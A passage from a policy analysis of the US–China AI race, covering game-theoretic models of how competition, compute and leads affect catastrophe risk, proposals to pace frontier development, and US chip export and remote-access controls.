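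The results assume that each increase in safety reduces speed by the same amount and that only the first system matters. A later model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager reaches a different conclusion about information. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) summarises the model as showing that making capabilities public lowers the risk, except when the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners nearly guarantees victory. Whether two states should want to see each other's progress therefore depends on how much a little extra recklessness would improve the chance of winning, which nobody knows in advance.

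### What more compute does to safety

The 2013 model takes each team's capability as given. In Jensen and colleagues' model, developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety, which is closer to the decision that a buildup involves. Performance grows with the compute used for it, raised to the power β. Safety grows with the compute used for safety, raised to the power α, but falls as performance rises. The parameter θ sets the rate of that fall, so when θ is high, more capable systems are much harder to make safe.

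If a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by *c*, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of *c* to the power α − θβ. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer has an 80% chance of avoiding disaster, or odds of 4 to 1. If θ is 2 and the developer doubles its compute, the odds fall to about 2.8 to 1, or 74%. If θ is 0.5, they rise to about 4.8 to 1, or 83%.

Developers can also change how they divide their compute, so Jensen and colleagues computed equilibria, sets of choices that no developer would want to change alone. For identical competitors, they found that more expensive compute makes a safe outcome more likely if θ is greater than α/β and less likely if θ is smaller. A buildup on both sides works like a fall in the price of compute. It would make AI less safe if danger grows with capability faster than safety research can use the extra chips, and safer if danger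 grows more slowly. Jensen and colleagues note that far less research exists on how safety scales with compute than on how performance does.

In the model, a large enough subsidy for one competitor can bring the risk of disaster arbitrarily close to zero, because the favoured developer can afford both to win and to be careful. Smaller subsidies are riskier. When θ is high, a subsidy that brings the competitors closer together encourages both to cut corners, and subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often lowers safety. A government therefore can't conclude that helping its own developers a little will make the world safer, even if it believes they are more careful than their rivals.

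*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also models firms that divide resources between speed and safety, and it assumes a very large reward for reaching AGI first. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the firms put more of it into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a threshold. Below the threshold, firms expect to gain from AGI, while above it they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. According to an article on the paper from the researchers' university (UChicago Harris, 2026), they race because a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

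According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few competitors, because developers can then spend more on both safety and capability. Matching China may not bring this benefit, even though only two states are involved, because the United States has several frontier developers that compete with each other as well as with China's.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three economists, reached a different result about the effect of adding competitors. In its model, an activity threatens everyone's survival once it passes an unknown threshold. The danger appears as soon as there are two competitors, but adding more makes them all less reckless. The most reckless competitor alone determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium, so a careful state could not make the race safe just by being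 careful. Whether a third entrant makes an AI race more dangerous seems to depend on modelling choices that nobody has tested against real races.

### When a disaster would ruin both sides

The risk of a shared disaster can also slow rivals down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed *g* whatever the firms do. A disaster can happen only when the more capable firm is beyond what safety knowledge can handle, and it permanently ends both firms' profits.

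A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. In the simplest case, disaster strikes at a constant rate λ whenever capability is past the safety line, and Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs for λ. Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and pacing is not. Above (1 − *g*)α, the reverse is true. Between the cutoffs, either can happen. More danger therefore leads to less racing. In one of their examples, α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

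Between the cutoffs, two cautious rivals could get stuck racing. Fudenberg and Koh consider a danger equivalent to λ = 0.9 and a discount rate of 3. Under their formulas, if the firms are tied on the safety line, each firm's payoff is 0.40 times its initial profit rate if both pace and about 0.34 times if both race, so both would prefer that both pace. But in their example of a firm with a small lead, the leader gets 0.3396 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, slightly less than the 0.3448 it gets by racing.

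The model differs from the 2013 model in two ways that matter for matching. First, only the most capable system creates danger, so a follower that races to catch up adds none until it passes the leader. In the pacing equilibrium, the follower always races, and the leader decides whether to wait for it. Second, stronger rivalry can make pacing possible at lower levels of danger. With a constant disaster rate, raising the rivalry parameter β from 1 to 1.5 lowers the first cutoff from 0.5 to 0.25, because firms that hurt each other more gain less from advancing together and so give up less by slowing down together.

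Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that develops in private can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that information tends to increase danger, but in their model teams choose their level of safety only once and use what they know to reduce it, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model firms can watch each other and punish a rival that speeds up.

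Fudenberg and Koh's results depend most on the assumption that each firm loses everything it has in a disaster. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China, and the assumption may fit states if their leaders believe the danger is real. A leader who thinks the risk is tiny will behave like a firm below the first cutoff, whatever the true risk is.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much competition speeds up development. In the model, three labs race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and each lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research. A lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all of them stand to gain.

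| | Share of compute on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan explains the differences by asking how much cumulative hazard one more month of delay must remove before a lab accepts it. Cumulative hazard is the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe over the race. Under a common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it removes at least 0.25 percentage points of hazard. Three separate labs demand 0.75 points, because each counts only its own third of the hazard that its speed adds. The prize adds 7.5 points, because a month's delay also gives rivals a better chance of winning. Racing labs therefore accept a month of delay only if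 it removes about 8.3 points.

More work on safety reduces the risk less than one might expect. In Gan's model, when every lab's safety share rises from 5% to 25% of compute, the labs respond by raising research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54%. Restraint by one lab also achieves little. If one of the three labs cuts research to 0.06%, the others cut theirs from 50% to 35%, but the risk is still 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about restraint, since in their model a firm that credibly commits to caution leads its rivals to slow down too.

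Gan's numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of competition so that racing labs would spend half their compute on research. If the starting risk is 25%, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. Compute in the model grows at a fixed rate whatever the labs do, so the model can show how competitors use the chips they have but not what happens when a state buys more.

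### An experiment with pairs of people

Direct evidence on how people behave in such races is scarce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants online and told each to act as a company developing a technology. In every round, players chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. A winner or tied player could then lose all their earnings to a setback. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

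Choosing Unsafe also earned more points in each round. Two Safe players earned 1 point each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. When one player chose Safe and the other Unsafe, the Safe player earned 0.6 and the Unsafe player 2.4. Games lasted nine rounds on average. At a maximum risk of 60%, always choosing Safe had a higher expected score than always choosing Unsafe only if the opponent also always chose Safe. Against that opponent, a player could expect 59 points from always choosing Safe and about 49 from always choosing Unsafe. Against an opponent who always chose Unsafe, the expected scores were about 5 and 27.

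The results supported neither of the preregistered hypotheses. Participants chose Unsafe about equally often in the 60% and 90% groups, and their risk attitudes, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% group later.

The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern was imitation. For a player who was level with the opponent and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not in another (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent,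 the estimates suggest that those ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

An experiment with pairs of strangers playing for small stakes is weak evidence about governments. A state's decision involves ministries, companies and armed forces, takes years to carry out, and relies on poor information about the rival. The participants, however, could see each other's moves, progress and accumulated risk. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, while the main worry about AI is harm to everyone. Every participant faced a competitor, so the experiment cannot show whether competition itself made them less careful.

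An Unsafe move also differs from a compute buildup. In the experiment, going faster and taking more risk were the same choice. A state that buys chips can go faster, but it can also use some of them for safety work. The imitation result is therefore better evidence about copying a rival's lax testing than about copying its data centres.

### Does a wide lead leave room for safety?

People who favour staying far ahead often present it as a safety policy. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called hopes for an international safety treaty fanciful and argued that a tight race would make arms control unstable. If a close race is the problem, a leader could make AI safer by building far more than any rival. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes Aschenbrenner as an example of the view that nobody can stop in an arms race.

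In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety rises with its gap over the second team, and Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough advantage lets one developer win and still be careful. But both models assume that a developer who can win safely has no reason to hurry. When speed brings profit, as it does for the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader may keep racing however far behind its rival is. A lead also helps only if it belongs to the developer deciding how careful to be. An American lead of seven months over China doesn't give OpenAI a lead over Anthropic, and either company may worry more about the other than about DeepSeek.

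The argument weakens further if the rival responds by building more compute. Suppose a leader in the 2013 model, with enmity at 1, builds enough to widen its lead from 0.4 to 0.6. The chance of disaster falls from 60% to 40%. If the follower then builds enough to restore the old lead, the risk returns to 60%, and both sides have more compute than before. Jensen and colleagues' analysis implies that the extra compute could make matters better or worse, while Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that it brings AGI sooner, which leaves less time to prepare.

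A buildup might also make the rivals more hostile, as in the security dilemma. If enmity starts at 0.5, a gap of 0.4 gives safety of 0.8 and a 20% chance of disaster. If the leader's buildup then widens the gap to 0.6 but raises enmity to 1, safety falls to 0.6 and the risk doubles to 40%, even though the leader is further ahead.

At present, China can add few chips in response to an American buildup, so the case for a wide US lead is stronger than it would be against a rival that could buy as many as it wanted. How much of that lead the United States could use for safety work depends on how many months China would need to catch up if American developers stopped. A follower that can't get chips can still try to keep up by testing less. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, cutting safety stops being worthwhile for the follower once the gap is wide enough. But results from Fernández Domingos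 and Han's participants weakly suggest that real people who fall behind may take the risk anyway.

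## How far can the leading state slow down before a rival overtakes it?

A state that leads in AI could use part of its lead to develop AI more slowly and carefully. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that AI companies improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to slow down. In a passage that Qian quotes, he writes that democracies can slow down on their own only as far as American companies' lead over Chinese companies allows. If they slow down more than that, he expects that Chinese projects "will pull ahead".

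Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if companies used the time for alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. By his own rule, the United States could not slow down that long alone, because its lead over China is only about seven months, or nine counting American companies' unreleased models.

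Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) puts the present American lead over China at "at least several months" and argues that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. In the better of its two scenarios, China has no models comparable to the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. According to the paper, such a lead would help with cyber defence, international rules and bargaining with Beijing, while a neck-and-neck race would push companies to skip safety tests and make governments reluctant to regulate. But any part of the lead that American companies give up by slowing down is no longer available for these purposes.

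People in Washington have not agreed that a lead of either 12 or 24 months would be enough. Several told Qian that the United States should get further ahead first and would then be more comfortable with pacing. When Qian asked how far ahead, nobody had a clear answer, and the proposed policies suggested that a larger lead is always better. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, had already asked which capabilities the United States needs a lead in, how large that lead should be and how long it should last.

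Qian thinks that people who fear China keep changing what would count as a sufficient lead. Chinese models have trailed on benchmarks for the past year, so these people point to China's other strengths, such as talent and data. Qian thinks these would hardly affect frontier progress during a period of pacing. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked on AI at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and Chinese companies have little reason to share their data with each other. Qian warns that unless supporters of a larger lead say how large is enough, they can always use "get ahead first" as an argument against slowing down. President Trump may already be arguing this way. According to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026), he opposes calls to slow down and has said that "whoever wins AI wins".

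### How a six-month lead can last a year

Under Amodei's rule, the leader can give up as many months as it is ahead. This may be too pessimistic for a leader that stops completely, because a follower that learns from the leader slows down as it runs out of things to learn.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a working paper, models a follower that makes progress in two ways. Its own research adds an amount *a* to its capability each month. Diffusion from the leader adds a share *d* of the capability gap *G*, so the follower's speed is *a* + *dG*. If the leader stops, the gap shrinks at that speed, and after *t* months it is

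gap = (*G* + *a*/*d*) × e^(−*dt*) − *a*/*d*

where *G* is the gap at the moment the leader stopped. The follower has caught up when this reaches zero, which gives

catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) / *d*, where *u* = *dG*/*a*

The ratio *u* compares what the follower was gaining from the leader with what it was gaining from its own research when the leader stopped.

Suppose the gap is 100 points, diffusion closes 13.3% of it each month, and the follower's own research adds 3.4 points a month. The follower initially advances 16.7 points a month. If the leader was moving at the same speed, its lead is 100/16.7, or six months. But *u* is 13.3/3.4, or 3.9, so the catch-up time is ln(4.9)/0.133, or 12 months.

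| Months since the leader stopped | Gap left (points) | Follower's speed (points a month) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 59 | 11.2 |
| 6 | 31 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 12 | 5.0 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 |

At its original speed, the follower would have caught up in month 6. Instead, it still has 31 points to go and must cover most of them through its own research. A follower that got nothing from the leader would keep its original speed and catch up in a time equal to the lead.

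Gan took the 12-month figure and a lead of four to eight months from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, then worked backwards to find how much diffusion would make the two consistent. If the lead is six months, diffusion must supply 80% of the follower's progress. That share falls to 58% for an eight-month lead and rises to 94% for a four-month lead. In Gan's full model, where growing compute and better AI both speed up research, the share is 81%.

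ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States. China would therefore need 13 to 14 months to reach a frozen frontier alone, assuming its effective compute grew as fast as the leader's had. Copying what it still could should shorten this, so the catch-up time would fall between today's lead and about 14 months. As a rough check, this range includes Gan's estimate of 12 months.

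The two approaches give different results, however, if China can no longer copy anything. The compute formula behind ChinaTalk's estimate implies that China would drop back to 13 or 14 months behind and then keep pace. In Gan's model, the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed, so China would keep falling further behind.

### The slowest speed that keeps the lead

Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting technical progress, so a slower leader is closer to his proposal than a stopped one. If the leader advances at a steady speed *v*, the gap changes each month by *v* − *a* − *dG*. It moves towards the level at which this is zero:

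resting gap = (*v* − *a*) / *d*

If the leader's speed, *v*, is at least as high as the speed of the follower's own research, *a*, the gap settles at zero or above and the follower never overtakes. If *v* is lower, the follower eventually overtakes unless the leader reaches the end of the race first. The leader only has to match the follower's own research, not the progress it makes by copying, because a follower that has drawn level has nothing left to copy.

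In the example above, the threshold is 3.4 points a month, about a fifth of the leader's full speed. A leader at a tenth of full speed would lose first place after about 16 months. A leader at half speed would never lose it, but the gap would shrink towards 37 points and the catch-up time would fall from 12 months to under seven. If that leader later had to stop because of an accident or a failed safety test, it would have much less time to fix the problem before the rival caught up.

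The full model covers the *takeoff period*, the same stretch of AI development that the three labs raced through in Gan's earlier model. It again lasts 18 months at full speed, with half of the leader's compute used for capability research. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles research speed. To go at 13% of full speed, the leader therefore needs about 1.7% of its usual research compute, or 0.86% of all its compute. At almost exactly that share, the takeoff period lasts 47 months, and the follower catches up just as the leader finishes.

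In the model, the leader can slow down a great deal, but not without limit. A leader that adopted the common rule from the three-lab model, which cut research to 0.06% of compute, would lose first place to a racing foreign follower after about 14 months. The leading state must also be able to hold its developers to a single speed, and Amodei acknowledges that some of the coordination he wants among American developers is legally difficult and would need government support.

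A leader that is overtaken during a pause can still finish first. If the leader pauses for 36 months while the follower keeps going, the follower passes it during the pause. But the leader restarts with three more years of accumulated compute, while the follower has only its own research to rely on, and the leader finishes first, in month 39.6. Whether a state could accept being behind in the meantime depends on what its rival could do with a temporary advantage, which the capability model does not cover.

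### Widening the lead before using it

Anthropic's proposals for a larger lead act on both parts of the follower's progress. Chip controls mainly reduce its own research, and measures against distillation reduce diffusion. For small changes, Gan finds that the two are about equally effective when the catch-up time is twice the lead. A 10% cut in either adds about 0.6 months. Larger changes give these results in the full model:

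| Change to the follower | Catch-up time | Longest pause the leader can take |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
| Growth of research capacity halved | 13.3 months | 13.4 months |
| Speed of own research cut by 25% | 13.5 months | 13.5 months |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 months | 15.2 months |

Halving diffusion adds 2.9 months and halving the growth of research capacity adds 1.3, but this does not make information security twice as good a policy as chip controls. Slowing growth takes time to have an effect because the follower keeps all the chips it already has. Gan also leaves out what each change would cost and whether a government could achieve it. Halving what Chinese developers learn from American ones would be very hard. Cutting their research speed by 25% would be very hard too, because Gan assumes diminishing returns, so they would have to lose about 44% of their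 research compute.

These gains are small next to Anthropic's 12 to 24 months, but they include only what the leader would gain immediately, before the gap itself changed. If diffusion halved and the leader kept going at full speed, the gap would also widen. In the constant-speed example, it would approach 200 points, which is a lead of 12 months and a catch-up time of 24. After a year, the lead would have reached only about nine months. A government that waited for the larger lead before slowing down would spend those months racing, and in Gan's scenario the whole takeoff lasts only 18 months at full speed. Qian's worry about "get ahead first" is therefore partly that the most dangerous models might arrive before the lead was large enough.

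### Slowing down while the rival races

A longer catch-up time improves safety only if slowing down reduces the risk. In Gan's model, using a capable model adds risk every month, and training a stronger one adds risk with every step up in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both risks. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability by about 64%. A slower leader therefore reaches each level with more safety knowledge, but it also spends more months there. The follower's systems are dangerous in the same ways, and its safety knowledge grows half as fast as the leader's does at full speed.

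Gan takes the assumption of a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from the AI Futures Project and applies it to a leader without a rival. The results depend heavily on this number. When Gan uses 25% instead, the risk from a race between the two countries falls from 80% in the main version to 28%. The figures below are therefore more useful for comparing policies than for judging how dangerous AI is, and Gan does not claim that the policies would rank the same way under all assumptions.

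| What the leader does while the follower races | Catastrophe risk if danger ends when the first country finishes | Catastrophe risk if danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Full-speed research, with safety raised from 5% to 25% of compute | 57% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, with research compute moved to safety | 29% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, with all compute moved to customers | 71% | 96% |
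| 5% research and 25% safety throughout | 41% | 86% |
| 0.85% research and 25% safety throughout | 67% | 67% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |

The 12-month pause has the lowest risk in the first column of results, but most of its benefit comes from the safety research done during it. A leader that used the same pause to serve more customers would still face a 71% risk. The pause also uses up the whole catch-up time, so the follower is level with the leader by the end. If the leader instead puts 5% of its compute into research and 25% into safety, the risk rises to 41%, but the catch-up time never falls below 4.5 months.

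A leader can also reduce the risk without slowing down. If it keeps research at full speed and takes compute from customers to raise safety work to 25%, the risk falls from 80% to 57%, and the catch-up time never drops below 9.9 months. A state that is unwilling to give up any of its lead could still do this, though its AI companies would lose sales.

If the leader slows down too much, the overall risk rises. At 0.85% research and 25% safety, the leader's own systems account for only about 4 percentage points of the risk, but takeoff lasts so long that the follower, which is still racing, accounts for 64.

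The monthly risk ceiling gives the worst result in the table. Under this rule, the leader slows down just enough to keep each month's chance of catastrophe below a fixed level. The rule hardly slows the leader early in the takeoff period, when the danger is low. At full speed, three-quarters of the leader's risk falls in the last three months, so the leader slows down most when its models are already very capable. Without a rival, the ceiling lowers the leader's risk from 75% to 65%. But a racing follower nearly catches up during the slowdown, and then two countries have highly capable systems, one of them with much less safety knowledge. The follower's contribution to the total risk rises from 13 percentage points to 47.

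A rule that makes researchers use AI models from several months earlier fails in the same way. It lowers the leader's own risk to 68%, but when there is a follower, it raises the risk from 80% to 87%. A regulator that tested its rules only on domestic developers could therefore choose one that increases the risk for everyone. Fixed shares of compute work better because they spread the delay over the whole takeoff period, including the early months when models are less dangerous.

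The best time to start a pause depends on how fast AI develops. When Gan doubles the length of a full-speed takeoff to 36 months, the best pause starts in month 15 instead of at the beginning, and the risk after the pause is 49% instead of 29%.

### If the rival's danger outlasts the race

The 80%, 29% and 41% figures all depend on Gan's explicit assumption that once one country finishes the takeoff period, neither country's AI is dangerous any longer. This could be true if, for example, the winner used its AI to prevent a disaster in the other country.

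Without it, the follower continues to the end, and its systems remain dangerous until then. The risk after a 12-month pause is then 94%, not much better than the 99% from racing. The rule with 5% research gives 86%, and the monthly ceiling gives 99%. The slowest rule in the table becomes the best, at 67%. Its result is the same in both columns because the two countries finish together.

The follower's safety work then matters more than the length of the leader's pause. If the follower's safety knowledge grew as fast as the leader's does at full speed, the risk after a 12-month pause would fall from 94% to 62%. If the follower instead kept its slower program but also adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk would be 47%. In a full-speed race, either change would lower the risk only to 94%. This suggests that a leader that slows down should share its safety findings, even with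 a rival from which it tries to withhold everything else. Safety knowledge may be hard to separate from the rest in practice, since a method that makes a model more reliable can also make it more useful.

### When the rival has more compute

Like the three-lab model, this one takes the growth of compute as given, so it cannot show how matching a rival's buildup would change the race. But it includes followers with different amounts of compute, and comparing them gives some idea of how much a buildup would matter.

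The follower is six months behind in every row of the next table. It relies less on diffusion as its own research gets faster. The first three columns are Gan's, and the last is calculated from Gan's formula for the smallest research share that keeps the leader ahead.

| Follower's own research speed, relative to the leader's | Share of its progress from diffusion | Catch-up time | Smallest research share for the leader |
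|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 81% | 12.0 months | 0.9% |
| 0.27 | 61% | 9.1 months | 4% |
| 0.42 | 41% | 7.6 months | 9% |
| 0.71 | 0% | 6.0 months | 25% |
| 1.00 | 0% | 4.4 months | 50% |

The follower in the first row does research as if it had only 1.7% of the leader's compute, and China has much more than that. If the United States has 7 to 16 times as much compute as China, and both countries use it equally well, then under Gan's diminishing returns China's own research speed would be 0.25 to 0.38 of the American speed. The table then implies a catch-up time of roughly eight to nine and a half months. On these assumptions, 12 months is too high an estimate, and the United States could stop for only a little longer than its measured lead.

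The United States would still have plenty of room to slow down without stopping. It could cut research to between 3% and 7% of its compute, because it would only have to match the amount of compute China puts into research. Parrack (2026) makes a similar argument in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, based on a 9-to-1 US advantage in compute. If China put half of its compute into research, the United States could match that with about 6% of its own. It would then have 17 times as much left as China for running AI in the economy and the armed forces. Parrack concludes that the United States can slow down because its real advantage is its compute rather than its lead of a few months.

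ChinaTalk also expects slowing down to shrink the lead less than people assume, because each step up in capability takes many times more compute than the last. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, a developer that gave up half its compute would fall back only about three months.

Parrack's ratio is smaller for individual companies. A leading American lab may have only about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks would make its research 1.9 times as fast. Parrack also warns that the American lead is unreliable as long as China can steal model weights or copy secret methods, and expects the labs to need government help to protect both.

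A follower's compute buildup shortens the time a leader can stop before being caught. In the constant-speed example, a follower that doubled its research compute would raise its own research from 3.4 to 4.8 points a month, and the catch-up time would fall from 12 months to 10. With four times the compute, it would fall to about eight. The leader could regain this time by buying more chips only if it used them to advance again. During a pause, it could use extra chips to do more safety research and to restart faster, but they would not slow the follower down.

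## Can controls on chips and rented computing hold a rival back?

A leading state can gain time by slowing the follower's buildup. The United States has tried this with China since 2022 by limiting the chips China can buy, and since November 2026 it has also limited the chips Chinese companies can rent abroad. These controls leave China with less compute than it would otherwise have. By the end of 2028, the newest rule could delay the growth of China's frontier compute by several months if the American government enforces it. It would probably delay the capabilities of Chinese models by much less.

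### Four years of American chip controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued its first broad chip controls on China on 7 October 2022. It wanted to restrict China's ability to buy and make advanced chips. In October 2023, BIS extended the licence requirement to Macau and all 22 countries under a US arms embargo, and said it would normally refuse applications.

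The 2023 rules also covered chips sent to other countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. But the rules left unclear whether a data centre in Malaysia that only rented its chips to a Chinese company held them "for" that company. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked regularly among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips. BIS had some idea of the risk by October 2023, when it asked for public comments on rented computing.

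The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 would have rationed chips worldwide. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) describes its three groups of countries. The closest American partners, 18 of them according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, would have had nearly unrestricted access, and embargoed countries such as China, Russia and Iran would have had none. Dozens of countries in between, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, would have faced national caps on computing power. A company there could have received more than six times the national allowance if it met strict compliance conditions. Rhodium Group inferred that one aim was to concentrate the training of large frontier models in the United States and among trusted partners.

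The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. It kept the older controls on China and warned that training models in foreign data centres for Chinese companies could be a sign of prohibited military use, but did not ban renting computing power. A year later, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) still described such rentals as perfectly legal, even in data centres inside the United States. Large cloud companies were investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and Chinese customers had reserved much of the new capacity for five to seven years. A bill to close this gap, the Remote Access Security Act, had passed the House of Representatives but had not become law.

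Meanwhile, the United States had made it easier to sell some chips to China directly. A rule in the Federal Register (2026), effective from 15 January, replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. The exporter must certify that the United States has enough of the product and that sales to China will not take factory capacity away from American customers. The rule also limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of those to American customers, and it requires an independent American laboratory to test every shipment and the buyer to screen its users. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes this as a move from strict exclusion to managed access.

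The Council on Foreign Relations called the policy strategically incoherent and unenforceable. Several of the policy's conditions do depend on promises that American officials would struggle to check, such as a Chinese buyer's promise to keep military users off its chips.

According to Hindustan Times, China has since effectively stopped imports of the H200 to push its companies towards domestic chips, though many H200s are said to be in Hong Kong and could go to the mainland if the shortage gets worse. China's government is therefore willing to give up some compute now to depend less on American suppliers later.

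### What the November 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security released its rule on rented computing, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will give a Chinese company access to a "significant volume" of computing power. The rule also covers companies from Macau and the other embargoed countries, as well as subsidiaries anywhere in the world whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. It refers to "Super Intelligence" instead of AI, as an executive order now requires.

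Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. At the earlier rough price of $25,000 per H100-equivalent, including the building and power supply, these would cost about $19 million. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

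The duty continues after the chips arrive. Suppose a data-centre company in Japan rents 500 H100s to a Chinese lab and has no other Chinese customers. It needs no licence because it is below the threshold. If it later rents the same lab another 500, it needs one, even though no chip has moved. Suppliers must also find out who a data centre's customers are. If the data centre won't tell them, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

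Companies that already rented more than the threshold to Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence or face future export restrictions. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that BIS guidance issued on 1 December set the deadline at 17 February 2027. BIS decides case by case, and ChinaTalk notes that the rule lists no factors for deciding. So a lenient BIS could approve much of the renting the rule was meant to stop.

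A separate requirement applies to five countries where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted to unauthorised users: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Advanced chips going there now need a licence, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list.

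The rule exempts computing power that a company uses only for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that an online service shows its users. The exemption requires a filing with BIS, according to the National Law Review, and Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) says it does not cover systems that include generative models. But the same chips can rank videos or train a language model, so BIS would need good information about what is running on them. That information would matter a great deal in the Malaysian state of Johor, where DayOne runs the two largest sites with links to Chinese tenants. DayOne earns 69% of its revenue from one technology company that has a short-video platform, and ChinaTalk believes that company is ByteDance.

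The rule is also open to legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise companies that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress. It now claims that renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

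The rule also has a gap for American data centres. ChinaTalk reads it as allowing a Chinese company to rent chips in Virginia, but expects BIS to clarify this point.

### How much compute the rule could stop

ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented abroad made up about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026, and a third of its compute that can train the most advanced models. The second share is higher because rented chips tend to sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, offers some separate evidence that leading Chinese labs depend on foreign chips. He found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese labs, and the labs could only have rented or smuggled those chips.

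Other estimates differ, partly because nobody publishes a full record of who rents what. The Institute for Progress puts rented compute at nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips at another fifth, according to Hindustan Times. If both figures are right, China gets more than two-fifths of its compute through routes the United States is now trying to close. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. It treats the low end as more likely if press reports are accurate, because the high end assumes that Chinese companies could rent much of the compute that American labs do not use.

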